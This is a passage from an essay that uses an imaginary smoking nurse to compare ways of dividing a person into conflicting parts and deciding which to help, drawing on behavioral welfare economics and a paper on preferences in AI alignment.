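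For a month she takes a trial drug that reduces activity in one small region of her brain. She still stands outside with her colleagues, but she smokes on only a quarter of those days. Nothing else in her behaviour changes.

When the price of cigarettes doubles, she smokes as often as before but switches to a cheaper brand. When her colleagues start meeting in a café that forbids smoking, she goes with them, orders the cheapest drink and hardly smokes on those days. Her resolve to quit has lapsed after every bad week at work.

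In the evolutionary story, people left more descendants if they kept their place in a group and if they repeated whatever had felt good. Finally, she says on a quiet Sunday that one part of her promised her dying father to stop smoking and another part just craves cigarettes. She sides with the promise, and says the same after an evening with her colleagues.

| Criterion | Parts it prefers | What a friend relying on it alone would do |
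|---|---|---|
| Prediction and compression | One that governs in company and mostly wants cigarettes, one that governs when she is alone and mostly wants gum | Bring cigarettes on days with colleagues and gum on the others |
| Causal mechanism | A planner, and a reaction to cigarettes in view | Get her the drug |
| Stability under intervention | One that wants company, one that watches her money | Invite everyone to the café and pay |
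| Evolutionary function | One that keeps her place in the group, one that repeats what felt good | Keep her in with her colleagues, even if she smokes |
| Reflective endorsement | The promise and the craving | Help her quit, even if she sees less of her colleagues |

In the first row, using separate rates for the two kinds of day shortens the record from 297 bits to 241, and stating the extra rates takes only about 6 bits. As with the drinker, a single agent would do equally well, so this row assumes that she has parts. In the second row, only the planner counts as a subagent, because the drug removed a reaction but did not change her aims. The third row omits the craving, which nearly vanishes in the café, and the promise, which no longer holds after a bad week. The craving would have looked stable if her colleagues had never changed their meeting place.

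The promise appears only in the last row. If her colleagues are smoking outside tonight, a friend could do any of five things, each supported by one criterion: hand her a cigarette, offer her the drug, move everyone to the café, leave her where she is, or take her home.

### Which parts exist and which part to side with

This disagreement is partly about what is going on inside her and partly about whose side to take. We can separate the two by changing one fact at a time.

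Suppose the trial had mixed up its tablets and she was taking a placebo. We would lose our evidence for the reaction in the second row, but the friend would have as much reason to respect the promise as before. Now suppose all the measurements are correct, but she thinks again, decides her father would have wanted her to enjoy herself, and sides with her desire to smoke. The friend should probably stop hiding her cigarettes, even though her record, her brain and her ancestors are the same.

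The first four criteria therefore mainly concern which parts exist, while endorsement mainly concerns which part has authority. The first four also conflict less than they seem to. She may smoke more in company because she reacts to seeing cigarettes, and she may seek company because of a mechanism with a long history. A scientist could accept all of this and have no view about whether she should quit.

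The division isn't perfect. When she says that one part craves cigarettes and another made a promise, she is also describing herself, and she could be wrong. The other criteria can sometimes give the friend a reason to discount a want. If she reaches for any cigarette she sees, even when she has just put one out, her reaching is little evidence of what she wants. But to base a decision on this fact, he must also assume that mere reactions don't deserve his help, and no brain scan could establish that.

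### Using some criteria to exclude and another to choose

One way to combine the criteria is to use the first four to rule out false descriptions and then let her choose among the rest. Suppose she says she smokes because long shifts exhaust her. If the record shows that she smokes just as often after short shifts, the friend can doubt her explanation without doubting that she wants to quit.

We should exclude a part only when we have evidence against it. If we required a brain region for every part, we would exclude the promise, even though the researchers tested only one region and weren't looking for promises. She would then have to choose between a planner and a reaction, and could fairly complain that we had left out what she cares about. If we start from the promise instead, the brain finding becomes useful, because the drug may make the promise easier to keep.

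The nurse's own choice is also an imperfect guide to what would be good for her. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes a man who can keep a sum of money or share it equally with a partner, and who shares it to avoid feeling guilty. He might be happier if somebody else gave him the whole sum. We can't find this out by letting him choose whether that should happen, because he would be responsible for that choice too and might refuse out of guilt. Similarly, the nurse might be happier if the hospital banned smoking at its doors, but feel too disloyal to her colleagues to ask for a ban. Bernheim says we could rule out some such explanations by assumption, but that useful assumptions are hard to justify.

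### Treating agreement as evidence

If several criteria pick out the same part, that seems a good reason to believe in it. Suppose her behaviour in the café is four times as likely if she has a part that wants company as if she doesn't, and a brain finding is three times as likely. If the two findings are independent under each hypothesis, together they multiply the odds that she has the part by twelve.

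Three rows of the table mention company or the group, but they agree less than they appear to. The part in the first row wants cigarettes when she is in company, whereas the part in the third row wants the company and is content without cigarettes, so the two would behave differently in the café. The evolutionary story isn't independent evidence, because we thought of it after seeing that she likes company. If she had avoided her colleagues, we could have said instead that people who kept away from crowds caught fewer diseases.

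Even real agreement about which parts exist would not show which one to help. If all four factual criteria detected the craving, we could be almost certain that she has one, but their agreement would not count in favor of giving her a cigarette.

### Acting only where every decomposition agrees

A more cautious policy is to keep every decomposition that passes and act only when they all recommend the same thing. Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, develop a version of this for choices that no single preference ordering can explain. They treat such choices as a compromise among conflicting preferences that the person holds at the same time, and infer those preferences from the choices. In general, more than one set of preferences fits, so they characterise all the sets that fit and use them to calculate bounds on how much a change could help or harm the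 person.

We could recommend a change that brought a gain of between 2 and 5 in every set, but not one that could bring anything from a loss of 1 to a gain of 5. Two pairs of subagents fitted the smoker at the outset. Giving her gum when she would have had nothing harms neither subagent in the first pair, but it harms the one in the second pair that mainly wants her to have nothing.

How much this policy can recommend depends on which decompositions we keep. Lee and colleagues' theorem on logarithmic pooling implies that a decomposition of the smoker can include almost any part. So whatever change a friend proposes, some decomposition that fits the smoker's choices contains a part that would lose by it. If we kept every such decomposition and required that no part lose, the friend could never make any change.

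Shortening the list of decompositions makes unanimity more likely, but even a short list will often be split. Suppose each decomposition has a 90 per cent chance of favouring the better of two options, independently of the others. Twenty decompositions will all favour it only 12 per cent of the time, and five will do so 59 per cent of the time.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, object that Green and Hojman's approach, which judges welfare by unanimity among the inferred preferences, can depart from standard welfare analysis even when a person's choices are consistent. Suppose, for example, that three motives decide by majority vote. Two rank a cigarette first, gum second, and nothing third, while the other ranks gum first, nothing second, and a cigarette third. The person always chooses a cigarette over gum and gum over nothing, so standard welfare analysis would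 rank the cigarette best, but the motives agree unanimously only that gum is better than nothing.

Bernheim and Rangel prefer to work with the choices themselves. They say that a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. In symbols,

x P* y if, for every menu X containing x and y and every condition d, y is not in C(X, d).

C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose. The condition *d* is a feature of the situation, such as the time of day or the order of a list, that may affect the choice but that a helper does not count as part of the options.

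This relation has no cycles. If someone unambiguously chose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*, they could not choose any of the three when offered all of them, but Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something. The relation also never ranks another option on a menu above one that the person sometimes picks from that menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other relation with this property makes fewer distinctions.

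Because the rule doesn't discard any choices, more than one option can count as best. In one of their examples, someone chooses strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour but takes nothing when there are thirty. Strawberry jam and no jam then both count as best from the long menu.

To see what the rule implies for the nurse's friend, suppose we ask the nurse to choose among four ways of ending the day. Her rankings, also imaginary, depend on when we ask.

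| When she chooses | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At lunch | Café | Gum | Nothing | Cigarette |
| After an ordinary shift | Café | Cigarette | Gum | Nothing |
| After a bad shift | Cigarette | Café | Gum | Nothing |

The rule ranks three of the six pairs of options. It puts the café above gum and nothing, and gum above nothing, but it doesn't rank a cigarette against any of them. Of the eleven menus with at least two options, it picks a single option from the four without cigarettes and leaves two options from each of the other seven. The friend wanted to know whether to prefer gum or nothing to a cigarette, and the rule doesn't settle that.

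In real data the rule often leaves fewer options. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2020) applied it to 102 students choosing among payment plans and to ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. The choices of 53 per cent of the students and all of the shoppers revealed cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Even for these people, the rule left an average of only about 1.3 options per menu.

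The nurse's average is 1.64, which isn't dramatically worse, although the rule fails on every menu that includes a cigarette. Bouacida and Martin explain that if someone wavers between two options but always prefers a third, the wavering makes no difference as long as the third is available. The nurse wavers between her top two options, so she has no better option to settle the matter. Choices of groceries and payment plans may also be a poor guide to addiction, where people are more likely to be divided about what they most want.

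The cautious approach can still rule out options when it can't identify the best one. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) ask whether a division of goods among several people would be efficient, meaning nobody could gain without somebody else losing, under any utilities consistent with those people's past choices. If it wouldn't, we can reject the division without knowing their actual utilities. Similarly, the friend can rule out leaving the nurse with nothing when he has gum in his pocket.

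The rule's recommendations don't depend on whether she has subagents. If each of the three times of choosing activated a different self, the rule would rank one option above another exactly when all three selves preferred it. Bernheim and Rangel prove this for cases where any menu can occur under any condition and the choices under each condition maximise some utility function. They point out that we can therefore use the rule without believing that the brain contains several decision-makers.

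### Deciding which choices count

Bernheim and Rangel also let us exclude some choices before applying the rule. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that these "suspect" choices are those made when something in the situation impaired the person's ability to attend to information, process it or carry out a decision. One could argue that a bad shift, or the sight of a cigarette, impairs the nurse in this way.

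| Choices that count | Pairs ranked, out of 6 | Menus with a single best option, out of 11 | Cigarette or gum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 4 | No answer |
| Only at lunch | 6 | 11 | Gum |
| Only after work | 5 | 7 | Cigarette |

Leaving out some choices makes the rule much more decisive, but the advice depends on which ones we leave out. Bernheim and Rangel describe the same dispute about choices made in advance and choices made at the time. Some people trust the earlier choice because temptation is further away, while others trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say the dispute can't be settled by looking at the choices, and they prefer to keep both and accept the ambiguity.

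### The case against an inner rational agent

Economists often resolve such ambiguities by treating some of a person's choices as mistakes and working out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that it models the person as an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that interferes with its plans. This decomposes the person into two parts and gives the inner agent all the authority, but they think there is no good reason to believe that agent exists.

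They test the idea with an imaginary man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent. SuperReasoner is like Joe except that he has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice should reveal what Joe really wants. But SuperReasoner may know everything about the pleasure of cake and the benefits of fruit and still find no reason to rank one above the other. He feels the same pull as Joe towards the more prominent food and breaks no rule of good reasoning by following it, so removing all of Joe's errors has not revealed a hidden preference.

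If a truly rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. Infante and colleagues see no sense in which Joe already had that ranking.

They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two companies sell identical electricity at different prices, someone who buys from the more expensive one has probably made a mistake. The mistake is harder to identify in an experiment they describe, where students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already been given one wanted $7.12 to sell it. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which price is wrong.

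A defender might identify the inner agent with System 2, the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists contrast with the fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 evolved later, as an addition to System 1, so we have no reason to expect it to produce a complete set of wants by itself. They allow that a two-system model may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. The nurse may well fit that model, but it would only describe how her two systems interact, and a friend would still have to decide which of them to support.

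*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which is about how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether their attitudes fit together. The nurse's resolve to quit conflicts with her plan to buy a packet on the way home, whether or not an inner agent notices. This avoids the doubtful psychology. But, as with Frankfurt's second-order desires, she could remove the conflict by giving up either the resolve or the plan, so the friend still doesn't know which to encourage. The philosopher Daniel Hausman also disputed the criticism of purification by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, which had targeted his defence of it among others. Their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), acknowledges that he does not fully endorse the approach they attacked.

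*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a related case against treating preferences as the final standard. It criticises the common assumption that a utility function can represent what a person values and that an AI system should try to maximise it. It argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some of those values may have no common measure. If the nurse has never had to weigh her promise against her friendships, there may be no rate at which she would trade one for the other, and so nothing for a machine to discover. Her preferences may also change or conflict across contexts, and then it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to match them.

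Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Such standards might require it to be honest with the nurse about the risks of smoking and not to tempt her just after a bad shift, and it could meet both requirements without knowing what parts she has.

### One packet and two requests

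Suppose the nurse gives her friend a packet of cigarettes at lunch and asks him not to return it that day, whatever she says. At six o'clock she asks for it back. Whether he keeps the packet or returns it, he grants one request and refuses the other, so he has to rank them for the evening even if he declines to say which comes from the real her.

Infante and colleagues suggest a standard for public policy under which officials would respect people's choices without trying to identify the preferences behind them. People who know that their choices depend on context might still want officials to respect those choices. This standard would suit a shopkeeper, who can sell the nurse whatever she asks for when she asks for it. It doesn't help the friend, because the nurse has made two conflicting choices about the same packet.

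The standards of a good assistant would also have to rank the requests. They might include a rule that a request made in advance binds the assistant for one night, after which it must return the packet. This is a sensible rule, but the people who agreed on it would have had to decide to put the lunchtime request first for that night.

Such a ranking can be modest. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using the patient's earlier, contradictory survey answers. They don't object to the doctor adjusting the answers to fit a consistent model, which they call regularisation, provided that nobody claims to have discovered what the patient really wanted. The friend could do something similar, perhaps with weights like those in Armstrong's synthesis, and treat the result as his own best attempt to decide for her.

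He still needs a reason to give one request more weight, and his best one is that she sided with the promise both on a quiet Sunday and after an evening with her colleagues. Since he may be wrong, he also has a reason to prefer help he can undo. If he keeps the packet overnight, he can return it in the morning, but if he persuades her colleagues to stop inviting her out, he may not be able to get her invited back.
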